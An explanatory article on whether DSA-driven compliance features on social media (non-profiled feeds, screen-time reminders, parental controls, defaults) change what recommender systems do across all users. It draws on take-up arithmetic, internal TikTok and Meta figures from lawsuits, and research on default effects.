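# Do compliance changes made under audit alter how the underlying system behaves?

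## What is a compliance change, and how far can it move overall outcomes?

A compliance change is a change a company makes to a product or procedure because a regulator or an auditor requires it. On social media, the familiar examples are features users can see, such as a button for reporting illegal posts, a switch that turns off the personalised feed, or a reminder that an hour has passed. Users don't see the optimizer, the part of the system that chooses what to show each of them in order to score well on a target. This target is called the objective, and it is usually some measure of how much people watch, click or comment. A platform can add a reporting button without changing the optimizer.

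The switch is enough if the regulator wanted to give users a choice. But if the aim was less compulsive use across the population, or fewer views of harmful videos, success depends on the aggregate outcome, a result summed over all users, which may hardly change. Much of the evidence comes from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, reduce them and pay for yearly audits. The same question applies to audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

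### How a ranking system chooses

Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes how a large platform chooses which posts to show a user. Because the platform holds far more posts than anyone could look at, a quick first pass cuts them down to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, based mostly on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. The system sorts the candidates by that prediction, makes some adjustments, such as keeping one prolific poster from filling the screen, and displays the result.

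"Engagement" means different things on different platforms. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. Facebook introduced a score in 2018 that it called "meaningful social interactions": a model predicted the probability of each kind of interaction with a post, such as a like, a comment or a reshare, and the system multiplied each probability by a weight that staff had set by hand. Leaving out a further adjustment for how close the user is to the poster, the score was

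score = sum over all kinds of interaction of (weight × predicted probability)

The weights strongly affect how posts are ranked. Facebook at first gave a like a weight of 1 and a reshare a weight of 30. Take two invented posts, one with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, the other with 4% and 0.5%. Their scores are 0.13 and 0.19, so the second post ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The scores become roughly 0.10 and 0.05, so the first post now ranks higher, although the predictions haven't changed.

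Social media recommendation systems are poor at predicting what one person will do. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan argues that the predictions are still accurate in the aggregate, which makes these systems powerful and sometimes dangerous. This is also a good reason to judge a compliance change by its total effect across users as well as by its effect on one user.

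Companies do change their objectives. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until about 2012, which rewarded misleading thumbnails, and then switched to watch time. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) records two compatible explanations for the switch, neither of which involves a regulator. Watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing, and it converted more directly into advertising.

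### Four levels of change

A company under regulatory pressure can act at four levels, and they differ in how close they come to the objective.

An interface change adds or alters a button, menu, notice or setting. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* lists many of these among the DSA's visible effects. For example, X put a reporting option behind the three dots on each post, and TikTok, Facebook and Instagram let users turn off the personalised feed. Offering that choice takes some engineering, since the platform needs another way to order posts, but users who don't change the setting still get the old feed.

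Changing a default changes what users get when they don't choose a setting. For example, TikTok and YouTube now make the accounts of users under 16 private by default. This can affect more of the system than it appears to, because strangers cannot see the videos on a private account, which means those videos are no longer candidates for strangers' feeds.

A company can also install a filter or remove a feature, which affects everyone in the relevant group whatever they would have chosen. Snapchat, Google and Meta stopped letting advertisers target ads at minors. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting children suggest disabling "streaks", the counters that reward daily use. Demotion also belongs at this level, because the platform pushes down posts that a separate classifier has flagged and leaves its engagement model unchanged.

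At the deepest level, a company changes the objective the system optimizes or the way the model is trained. Facebook's cut to the reshare weight and YouTube's move from clicks to watch time were both changes of this kind.

The level of a change determines how it can affect outcomes. An interface change works only through people who use it (or through the data their use generates), while a change to the objective reaches every user on the next refresh. But a deeper change does not necessarily have a larger effect. A new default may well do more than a small adjustment to the model.

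### What the Digital Services Act requires

Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, explain that some DSA duties apply to every online intermediary, further duties to services that store users' content, more again to online platforms, and a last set to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Seven articles matter most for judging whether fixes work. Their provisions, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, are as follows.

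- Article 16: services that host content must give people an easy electronic way to report items they consider illegal.
- Article 27: online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems and, where users have several options, put the control for choosing among them within easy reach of the feed.
- Article 34: very large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that their service creates, including risks from its algorithms.
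- Article 35: they must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.
- Article 37: they must pay for an independent audit every year, which ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
- Article 38: they must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on a profile of the user, known as a non-profiled feed.
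- Article 40: they must give regulators, and researchers whom regulators have vetted, access to data.

A platform can fully comply with Articles 16, 27 and 38 without changing its objective. Article 35 is less clear because it requires "effective" measures. These "may include" adapting online interfaces or "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems", among other options. A regulator can therefore argue for a change to the model, but the text does not plainly require one. Much depends on how the Commission, and eventually the courts, interpret "effective".

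*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), published in February, found that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem to be effective because they are "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction", and that parental controls may fail because they demand time and skill from parents. The Commission considered these interface changes too weak and wanted TikTok to change its basic design by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing real breaks, and adapting its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

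In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* challenged the ranking directly. It concerns the "rabbit hole effect", the recommender system's tendency to serve more and more of whatever a user has dwelt on. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them.

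### Three tests of a fix

Suppose a platform adds a switch for a non-profiled feed. A compliance audit, which checks that required controls and procedures are in place, shows whether the switch exists and works as described. The take-up rate, the share of eligible users who turn the switch on, shows whether people use it. Only an outcome audit, which measures what the system does to its users before and after the change, can show whether the aggregate outcome moved.

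Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the next, as an example from outside social media shows. Gamba and colleagues compare recommender systems with robo-advisors, automated investment services that give each client a risk questionnaire, partly because the completed form gives supervisors something to check. The questionnaire exists and every client completes it, because they cannot get a portfolio otherwise. Yet audits of commercial services between about 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category, and that two firms could give the same client the same risk label but substantially different portfolios. Firms also added explanations of their recommendations to meet legal expectations, and some of these explanations raised clients' trust without improving their understanding.

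Audits of feeds also need to test whether a compliance change exists. Gamba and colleagues report that early audits of DSA compliance found limited implementation of the user choices the law requires. The European Commission has acknowledged that its list of visible changes proves little on its own, and promised to check whether the first steps "are genuine and what impact they have".

### The arithmetic of take-up

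How far can an option move a total when only some people take it? Let p be the take-up rate. Let w be the takers' usual use relative to the average user's, so that w = 2 means people who normally spend twice as long on the app as others do. Let e be the proportional change in their use once they have taken the option. Takers then account for a share p × w of all use. If that share changes by e and everything else stays put,

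change in the total ≈ p × w × e

Companies use much the same reasoning about their own products. Deng and Hu (2015), both then at Microsoft, call it dilution in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*. The overall effect of a feature is its effect on the users it reaches, multiplied by their share of all users.

| Situation | p | w | e | Change in total use |
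|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user in a hundred opts in | 1% | 1 | −35% | −0.35% |
| The same, but takers are heavy users | 1% | 2 | −35% | −0.7% |
| Take-up needed for a 5% fall | 14.3% | 1 | −35% | −5% |
| The option becomes the default and 80% keep it | 80% | 1 | −35% | −28% |

These figures are illustrative, because the take-up rates are invented. The 35% comes from *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), an experiment that gave some users of a TikTok-like Indian platform random posts in place of ranked ones. The figure in the last row is eighty times the one in the first, even though the feed on offer is the same in both.

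The formula also shows why a better menu is unlikely to close the gap. If a redesign doubles the number of people who find the switch, the fall goes from 0.35% to 0.7%. And p and e probably trade off. People will likely go on spending time on a non-profiled feed they like enough to keep, so a platform that improves that feed may raise take-up but shrink the effect per person.

People who opt in to a random feed may respond more or less strongly than the people in the experiment, who did not ask for one. In the default case, the 20% who switch back may well be the heaviest users. If those who stay normally use the app 0.8 times as much as the average user, the fall is 22.4% rather than 28%.

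The term e must be the change in the takers' combined use, which can differ greatly from the average of their individual percentage changes. If one taker goes from ten hours a week to five and another from one hour to 54 minutes, the average cut is 30%, but their combined use falls by 46%. Deng and Hu found practitioners making a related mistake. In their example, a search feature saves one user 100 milliseconds in one session out of two and another user 20 milliseconds in one session out of ten. The true average saving per user is 26 milliseconds, but a commonly used formula gives 18 because it averages the effects and the exposure separately before multiplying them.

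That mistake arises with ratios. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to a given kind of content, is a ratio and one of the figures regulators care about most. If takers watch 35% less of everything, and their mix of videos was the same as everyone else's, harmful views fall but prevalence does not change. A platform could truthfully report either number. To calculate prevalence, one has to work out harmful views and total views separately before dividing.

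Features that reach few users barely change company-wide figures. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the overall effect of such a feature was typically below 0.1%, and the company required teams whose feature reached less than 20% of traffic to analyse the affected users separately. An auditor who sees a flat total therefore cannot conclude that the option has no effect on the people who use it, and a large effect on those people does not show that the total has changed.

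### Spillovers and adaptation

The product p × w × e assumes that nothing happens beyond the takers and that the system stands still. Two further terms relax this:

change in the total ≈ p × w × e + s + a

Here s is spillovers, meaning effects on other users or other apps, and a is adaptation, meaning how the optimizer and the people who tune it respond. Either can add to the first term or cancel it.

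People who spend less time on one app often spend more on another. In Kalra's experiment, the most affected users reported spending more time on other platforms. If takers move half of the time they save to a rival app, a 0.35% fall on the first platform is a net saving of about 0.18%. A regulator worried about total screen time should count this shift against the fix, but one concerned with a particular ranking system perhaps should not.

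Spillovers between users are harder to predict, because posts spread from person to person. Narayanan simulated a post moving through a network and reduced the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. He stresses that the nonlinear relationship is what matters, not the particular numbers. So for content that spreads by resharing, a few well-placed takers might remove far more exposure than p × w suggests, or none.

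Kalra changed the feed for only 1% of the platform's users, so video creators had no reason to change what they made. If everyone were switched, creators would start making whatever does well on the new feed, which could recover some of the lost viewing time. But if every platform had to switch at once, users would have fewer alternatives, and total use might fall further than the experiment implies. Company experiments also assume that one user's behaviour doesn't affect another's, an assumption that fails for harms to society as a whole. The 28% in the table is best read as what the formula gives when s and a are zero, not as a forecast.

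Adaptation can undo a change even when the company made it in earnest. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight on reshares to repair a score that had helped outrage spread, but it left the weight on comments high. Narayanan thinks posts written to provoke comments probably did better after the change, and divisive posts provoke comments. He adds that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

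### Why the old optimum survives

Suppose an optimizer chooses the most engaging of three possible feeds. Feed A scores 100 on engagement and gives 5% of its views to harmful content, feed B scores 98 and gives 4%, and feed C scores 90 and gives 1%. Without regulation, the optimizer chooses A. If a regulator then requires a reporting button, feed A with the button is still allowed and still scores highest, so the optimizer still chooses it. Economists would say the constraint does not bind, meaning that the best choice is the same with or without the rule.

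Suppose instead that the regulator bans a feature that feed A depends on. The optimizer switches to feed B, the next best for engagement, and the harmful share of views drops by just one percentage point. Only a rule about the outcome, such as a 2% cap on harmful views, moves it to feed C. These results would be the same even if the engineers acted in good faith and built an excellent button.

Documented cases fit this picture fairly closely. According to leaked documents described by Narayanan, Facebook trained a model in early 2021 to recognise posts that users judged "bad for the world", and began to demote them. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one. App opens in effect served as a guardrail metric, a business measure that a new feature must not reduce by more than a set amount if it is to be released.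 Gamba and colleagues cite a similar report that YouTube designed safety layers, added under regulatory pressure, in ways that limited their effect on watch time. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, by the computer scientist Laura Edelson and her co-authors, compares feeds with cars, for which the safest design is not always the most profitable.

This picture treats the objective as fixed, but companies set their own objectives. A DSA fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which is enough to make a board reconsider what its engineers should maximise. A rule that doesn't change the optimizer's best choice might therefore still work by leading management to change the objective. Real ranking systems also aren't exactly at an optimum. Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of what they build. If so, even a modest intervention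 could shift outcomes in a direction nobody planned.

### When a small take-up can still matter

A 0.35% fall in total use may be irrelevant if harm is concentrated in a few people and they are the ones who opt in. Kalra found that showing random posts cut exposure to toxic content by 27% on average, but by 49% among the users who had seen the most of it. The same arithmetic works here if w is the takers' usual exposure to harmful posts relative to the average. If the 1% who opt in see twenty times as many harmful posts as the average user, and the option halves that number, harmful views across the platform fall by 10%. (These figures are again invented.) If a rule exists to protect a small group, such as teenagers with eating disorders, the platform-wide total is the wrong measure of its effect.

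This argument depends on who takes the option. It holds if people in difficulty seek it out, but if the takers are careful users who were at little risk anyway, the multiplier on harm is below 1 and the effect is even smaller than the take-up rate suggests. The Commission's complaint about parental controls points towards the second case, since the families with the least time and skill to set them up may be the ones who need them most. Testing the argument therefore requires data on who takes the option as well as how many do.

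The other route is through the training data. TikTok, for instance, offers a "Not Interested" button and keyword filters as ways to adjust the feed. When a user rejects or reports a video, a model trained on that response can also change what it recommends to people who never use these controls. If that happens, the term a is positive for the user and possibly large, and a control that 1% of people use could change what the other 99% see.

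Such signals make up a small share of the data, which limits their effect. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million interactions, nearly all of them implicit, such as watching a video or swiping past it. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs up or down because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches. Earlier research cited in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that following accounts and watch time had the greatest influence on TikTok's feed. TikTok advises people in its documentation to "simply use and enjoy the app" if they want a better feed.

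A rare signal can still have a large effect if the platform gives it enough weight. Reshares are rarer than likes, but Facebook counted each one thirty times as much. A platform could likewise weight rejections heavily, or give them no weight at all, and the button would look the same to users.

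## How many people use the controls, and how much does the default decide?

Platforms rarely publish take-up rates, so most of the known figures come from lawsuits. In the United States, state attorneys general, school districts and families accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of designing their products to keep minors hooked. The companies had to hand over internal documents, parts of which have appeared in court filings and in reports by the plaintiffs' expert witnesses. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, compares this material with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok publish under the DSA.

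### Take-up inside TikTok and Meta

| Control | How users get it | Take-up | Group and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok daily limit reminder | Default since 2023 | 77–91% | Users, January 2024 to January 2025 |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | Opt-in | About 1.5% | Users, same period |
| TikTok sleep reminders | Opt-in | 0.7–1.8% | Users, same period |
| Meta "Take a Break" | Opt-in | 0.4% | Teens, after launch |
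| Instagram parental supervision | Opt-in | 0.38% | US youth users, March 2025 |
| Facebook parental supervision | Opt-in | 0.15% | Minors, undated |
| Instagram "Not Interested" | Button | 0.029% | Users, November 2023 to April 2024 |

Less than 2% of the group offered each control in the table used it, except for the daily reminder, which TikTok turned on by default. Instagram's parental supervision covered about one in 260 American teenagers.

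The companies expected this. Before launching "Take a Break", Meta forecast that 99% of teens would not use it, and it predicted no "ecosystem impact" on time spent or revenue. According to a complaint filed by Massachusetts, TikTok expected "no impact" on time spent from an option to mute notifications, or from Family Pairing, which links a parent's account to a teenager's. In both cases the reason was low expected adoption. In effect, product teams multiplied a small p by whatever e might be and concluded that they could release the feature safely.

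These figures need some caution. Plaintiffs and their experts chose which documents to quote, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present other evidence or interpretations of the data. Nearly all the numbers describe American users. Some are undated, and some predate redesigns.

One of these figures may also be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Chapman and Steinberg report a second figure for parental controls on Instagram in March 2025, 0.0038% of users. As a proportion, 0.38% is 0.0038, so somebody may have added a percent sign to a number that was already a fraction. Alternatively, the smaller figure might describe all Instagram users rather than American teenagers, in which case both could be right. The "Not Interested" figure comes from the same table. If it contains the same error, the true take-up is 2.9%, which is still low but would give the ranking model a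 hundred times as many rejections to learn from.

### What the European reports disclose

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for the EU reports that 2,619,937 users there had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg object that nobody can tell from this number whether the tool is working. Comparing it with the total number of users helps only a little. TikTok was reporting roughly 150 million monthly users in the EU at about that time, so the share is about 1.7%. The exact total hardly matters here, because the share would be only 5.8% even at the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

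The filter figure is close to the American figures for opt-in tools, which is some evidence that European users behave similarly. But it counts anyone who has set up a filter, even if they only blocked one hashtag once, and TikTok did not say how many videos the filters removed.

The most useful number for judging the DSA would be the share of users who choose the non-profiled feed. Very large platforms have offered one since the summer of 2023, but none appears to have published that figure. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's summary of *Measuring Risk*, neither Meta nor TikTok discloses the adoption, usage or outcome data needed to tell whether the safety features in their EU assessments are effective. The 1% used in the previous section's arithmetic is therefore still a guess, though take-up of the other opt-in controls suggests it is about right.

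### The reminder that most users have

TikTok's daily limit reminder is the only control in the table with high take-up, and its effect on viewing time is the best documented.

Sources disagree about who gets the limit by default. Chapman and Steinberg write that TikTok made it a default for all users in 2023. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, describes it as a 60-minute default for minors that adults can turn on, and Massachusetts also describes it as a feature for teenagers. If Isola is right, the 77–91% probably refers mainly to minors, since so many adults seem unlikely to have opted in.

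Teenagers can easily keep using TikTok after reaching its one-hour limit. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, the app asks "Ready to close TikTok?" and shows them the passcode for continuing, which is 1234. After entering it once, they get no more prompts that day. They can also set the limit anywhere between 40 minutes and two hours, or turn it off. The state alleges that TikTok considered making users create their own passcode but decided against it because this would add "friction".

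TikTok tested the reminder before and after it became the default. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Kentucky's attorney general had redacted these figures in a complaint, but the redaction was faulty and reporters recovered them by copying and pasting the text. Massachusetts's public complaint describes a March 2023 experiment that is probably the same one, but the minutes are blacked out.

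A fall of 1.5 minutes is 1.4%. The experiment averaged across everyone who was given the reminder, including those who turned it off, so this figure is the earlier formula's p × e. Dividing it by a take-up of 77–91% gives an effect of 1.5–1.8% on those who kept the reminder. This estimate is rough because the take-up figures date from a year after the test. By comparison, the random feed in Kalra's experiment cut use by 35%. TikTok's default raised p about as high as it can go, but e was so small that average use barely fell.

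Even this weak reminder reduced total use more than a drastic option would if few people chose it. If 1.5% of users opted in to a random feed, for example, total use would fall by about 0.5%, roughly a third of the reminder's effect.

Chapman and Steinberg cite a larger estimate from a plaintiffs' expert, who describes randomised tests of TikTok's screen-time tools in which minors' use fell by "about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes on weekends". That averages 11 minutes a day, more than seven times the Kentucky figure, though the two may well describe different tools or different groups of minors. The Kentucky figure is safer to use for the reminder itself because it comes with before and after values and a named feature. Even on the larger estimate, the average teenager would still have spent about 97 minutes a day on TikTok. Eleven minutes is 10% of the average teenager's use, but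 less than 5% for someone who spends four hours a day on the app.

Encouraging TikTok users to take breaks may lead some of them to spend more time online, according to the University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025). Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan found this when they examined users' daily activity to see whether built-in reminders and time limits changed it.

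### How much time a safety feature may cost

Product teams at large platforms commonly use guardrail metrics, which limit how much a change may reduce measures such as time spent, and the lawsuits show the limit TikTok set for its own safety tools. Kentucky quotes TikTok's global head of research and development as willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time features for groups such as minors and excessive users. Massachusetts cites the same 5% limit from a September 2021 document that sought approval for a dashboard showing people how long they had spent on the app.

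Chapman and Steinberg calculate that 5% allows the tools to cut 12 minutes a day for a teenager at the 90th percentile of use, who spent about 242 minutes a day on TikTok. That would leave 3 hours 50 minutes. Someone on the app for six hours could lose 18 minutes. Commenting on one of the tests, an employee gave a reason for the concern: these users see advertisements, so a fall in their viewing "could also lead to revenue loss".

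The threshold for the 60-minute reminder seems to have been looser. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. If all teenagers had obeyed the reminder, their average daily use would have fallen from 108.5 minutes to at most 60. That drop of at least 45% would have been more than four times the threshold for revisiting the design.

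The way TikTok defined success seems to have weakened the reminder more than the guardrail did. The measured fall of 1.4% was well within either ceiling, so TikTok could have strengthened the design considerably without breaching the guardrail. Allyn and colleagues report that TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and that a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive called the separate "take a break" videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". In an internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them.

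TikTok also turned down stronger measures, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. In 2022 a digital wellbeing team gave top priority to showing users a non-personalised feed, and the state alleges that chief executive Shou Chew "blocked" it because of its "negative business impact". The state says TikTok also decided against a mandatory 15-minute break. If these allegations are accurate, management rejected the tools likely to have a large effect and released the rest. This would explain why a long list of safety features can have little effect, which a regulator would miss by only counting them.

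TikTok disputes this account. Its spokesman Alex Haurek said that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed out that the company had introduced default screen-time limits voluntarily. Checking how a new feature affects usage is also normal business practice, and TikTok was willing to lose 5% of its heaviest users' time, a far larger loss than most product changes cause. For a regulator, the important facts are that TikTok set a ceiling on the loss, measured against it, and included neither the ceiling nor the results in its DSA risk assessment.

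Meta had a different kind of limit, on how much harm a ranking change could do. Plaintiffs cite technical documentation that allowed such a change to worsen safety by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for the general population. Chapman and Steinberg caution that this is how the document reads on its face. On that reading, Meta tolerated more than twice as much deterioration for teenagers, the group its public safety features are mostly meant to protect.

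### A choice that resets itself

A user can opt in to a non-profiled feed and still see very little of it. This was the issue in a Dutch case against Meta.

On Facebook and Instagram, the non-profiled option shows posts in chronological order from accounts the user follows. Ašmane and McNamee (2025), writing for the research group EU DisinfoLab, report that Instagram users on Android had to go through several menus to find it. They had to switch back to the personalised feed to reach their direct messages, and the personalised feed returned whenever they reopened the app.

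In *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (a German civil-rights group) and three other organisations asked the Irish regulator to act on the same problem. The groups had examined both apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. Between the last two checks, they found one slight change to the interface. Meta had moved a box labelled "Feeds" from the bottom of a menu to the top. The groups concede that the DSA does not explicitly give users a right to make the non-profiled feed their default, but they derive one from Article 27's rule on easy access and Article 25's ban on manipulative design.

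Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group that had joined that complaint, also sued Meta in Amsterdam. In October 2025 the court found Meta in breach of the DSA and ordered it to give Dutch users a choice that lasts. Meta appealed, and the court gave it until 31 December 2025 to comply. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", August 2026), Bits of Freedom reports that it won twice and that its staff had used Meta's apps more than ever in the preceding months to check whether Meta was carrying out the court's orders. The title implies that the setting now stays where users put it.

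When a setting resets on every visit, people can quickly tire of choosing it again. According to the Massachusetts complaint, the average teenager visits TikTok 16 times a day. Suppose someone opens Instagram that often, prefers the chronological feed, and has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of giving up on it for good at each visit. The chance that this person is still using it is 0.98 to the power of 16, or 72%, after one day and 10% after a week. With a setting that lasts, the user makes the decision once. A company could therefore report that a large number of people had "used" the alternative feed in a given month, even though nearly all viewing continued on the personalised one, so the share of viewing time is the better measure.

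Neither Meta nor Bits of Freedom appears to have published usage figures from before and after the change. Those figures would be useful because the ruling created a good natural experiment. The feed on offer stayed much the same, the setting became permanent in the Netherlands, and other EU countries could serve as a comparison. Meta must have the data, and a regulator or researchers with access under Article 40 could ask for it.

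Ašmane and McNamee found that in the yearly audits, Facebook's auditor reported a missing non-profiled option only for Facebook Dating and did not object to users having to keep repeating their choice. The Irish media regulator has since opened two investigations into whether Meta's interfaces steer people away from non-profiled feeds, according to AllMind's *Meta faces probe over user feed choice on Instagram and Facebook*.

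### How strong are defaults?

TikTok's 1.5% and 77–91% figures are for different tools, so the gap between them may not be entirely a default effect. A better comparison would be how many people used the daily limit before TikTok made it a default, but the published figures don't include that. Research on defaults elsewhere gives some idea of how much of the gap the default explains.

The best-known study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), examined a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they declined. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before. Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, a rate few employees had chosen when they had to pick one themselves.

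Later work found that automatic enrolment had a much smaller effect on long-run saving, which the policy was meant to increase. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, followed nine such plans over the longer run. After accounting for people changing jobs, and for the many who withdrew their money when they left, it found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by about 0.6% of income.

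Organ donation follows a similar pattern. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that about 12% of Germans had consented to donate their organs, compared with over 99% of people in neighbouring Austria, where everyone is a donor unless they object. But being a donor on paper does not guarantee a transplant, which also depends on relatives and hospitals. In *Opt-Out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates* (2024), Mattea Dallacker and colleagues looked at five countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out and found that donation rates did not rise.

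In both fields, then, the default moved enrolment a great deal and the outcome much less, as it did with TikTok's reminder.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), combined 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise take-up of an option from 50% to about 75%, but from 1.5% to only 5–7%. The studies varied widely, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the default only partly explains TikTok's figures. Users can dismiss a reminder in a second, so they have little reason to turn it off. A non-profiled feed that they disliked would bother them at every visit, and more of them would find the switch. The previous section assumed that 80% of users would keep such a feed, which may be too high.

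Even the 0.68 is probably an overestimate, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. A larger meta-analysis in 2022, which covered all kinds of "nudges" (changes to how a choice is presented), put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (2022), and the average fell to 0.04. They found the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults. The size of the jump at Madrian and Shea's company suggests that defaults do have some effect, but an average from this literature shouldn't be applied to a feed.

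Companies tend to report only how many people keep a default. After 10pm, TikTok interrupts the feeds of users under 16 with a full-screen reminder with calming music and breathing exercises, followed by a second screen that is harder to dismiss. In a news release quoted by Fortune, TikTok said that in the countries where it had tried this, "the vast majority of teens decide to keep this reminder on". The quoted passage reports take-up, but not how many of those teens went to sleep earlier.

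### Apple's tracking prompt

A company can also set no default and make everyone choose. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The user has to tap either "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". Before that change, apps could track iPhone users unless the users found and turned on a setting that prevented it, which only a minority had done.

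Most people refused tracking. Industry estimates of the share who allowed it ranged from about a quarter to a little under half, depending on whom the analysts counted. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, or about 8% of its 2021 revenue.

Apple's prompt had more effect than interface changes are supposed to have, although the previous section's classification makes it one. First, the prompt reached everyone and refusing took no more effort than agreeing, so p was large. Second, when someone refused, Apple withheld the phone's advertising identifier. Meta's advertising system needed that input, and without it could no longer easily link seeing an ad to buying the product. A reminder that an hour has passed, by contrast, doesn't remove any input from the ranking model.

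The companies adapted. Meta rebuilt its ad targeting to rely less on the missing data, and its revenue rose by 16% in 2023 after a slight fall the year before. Competition and a weak advertising market also hurt Meta in 2022, so its $10 billion figure is only an estimate. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change and found about as much tracking software in both versions. Some apps had begun to recognise phones by other means.

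Apple also differs from a regulator in that it has its own advertising business and controls the operating system, so it could cut off the data itself rather than ask Meta to do so. A regulator that wants the same result would have to specify what the company must stop doing when a user says no, as well as what the screen should look like.

### Does low take-up mean that users are content?

A platform can reply that people don't use the controls because they don't want them. If 98.5% of users leave screen-time breaks switched off, perhaps they like the app as it is, and a regulator who overrides their choice is being paternalistic.

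Many TikTok users probably have no strong view about these reminders and keep whatever setting they are given. Most also leave the daily limit reminder switched on, so if keeping a default showed a preference, they would want to be reminded about their screen time but not to take a break or go to bed. Johnson and Goldstein tested the effect of defaults on organ donation in an online experiment. They found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Someone who saw only the opt-in result would have concluded that most people did not want to donate.

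No comparable experiment with a feed is public, so the evidence on what users want comes mainly from surveys. In Meta's survey of Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they liked, and nearly 20% said they had a problem controlling their time. Plaintiffs' experts cite TikTok surveys in which users wanted more tools for managing screen time; one expert puts the share at 20–43% and another at 59%. It is easier to say one wants to cut down than to do it. On most of these figures the majority did not complain, so contentment may well explain why many users don't use the controls. But even the lowest estimate of demand is more than ten times the take-up of screen-time breaks.

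Lack of awareness explains some of the difference. TikTok found that 37% of users knew its screen-time tools existed. If everyone who turned on breaks belonged to that group, about 4% of the group did so. Telling every user about the tools might therefore raise take-up of breaks from 1.5% to about 4%, which would still leave most of the gap.

Friction probably accounts for more. One of the experts counted seven steps to adjust the settings. According to internal TikTok documents quoted by Massachusetts, many of the tools sit "behind a somewhat hidden series of menus" and should have more prominent entry points if the problem really matters. Consultants from Boston Children's Hospital gave TikTok the same advice. The tools may also not help much once people find them. In TikTok's research, users asked for more complex passcodes and for waiting times before they could continue watching. People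 who don't use a reminder they can dismiss in a second may therefore still want a stronger control.

There is better evidence that people will use a tool that works. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a field experiment that gave some participants an app for setting their own screen-time limits. Their use fell by about 16%, according to the original paper, published in 2022. Another group was paid to cut down and kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests they had not been content with their earlier use. However, the participants had signed up for a study of their phone use, so they may have been keener to change than most people.

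The contentment argument applies less well to minors, because it depends on people being able to act on their preferences. According to TikTok's documents, minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time". Parents can step in, but parental supervision has some of the lowest adoption rates in the table.

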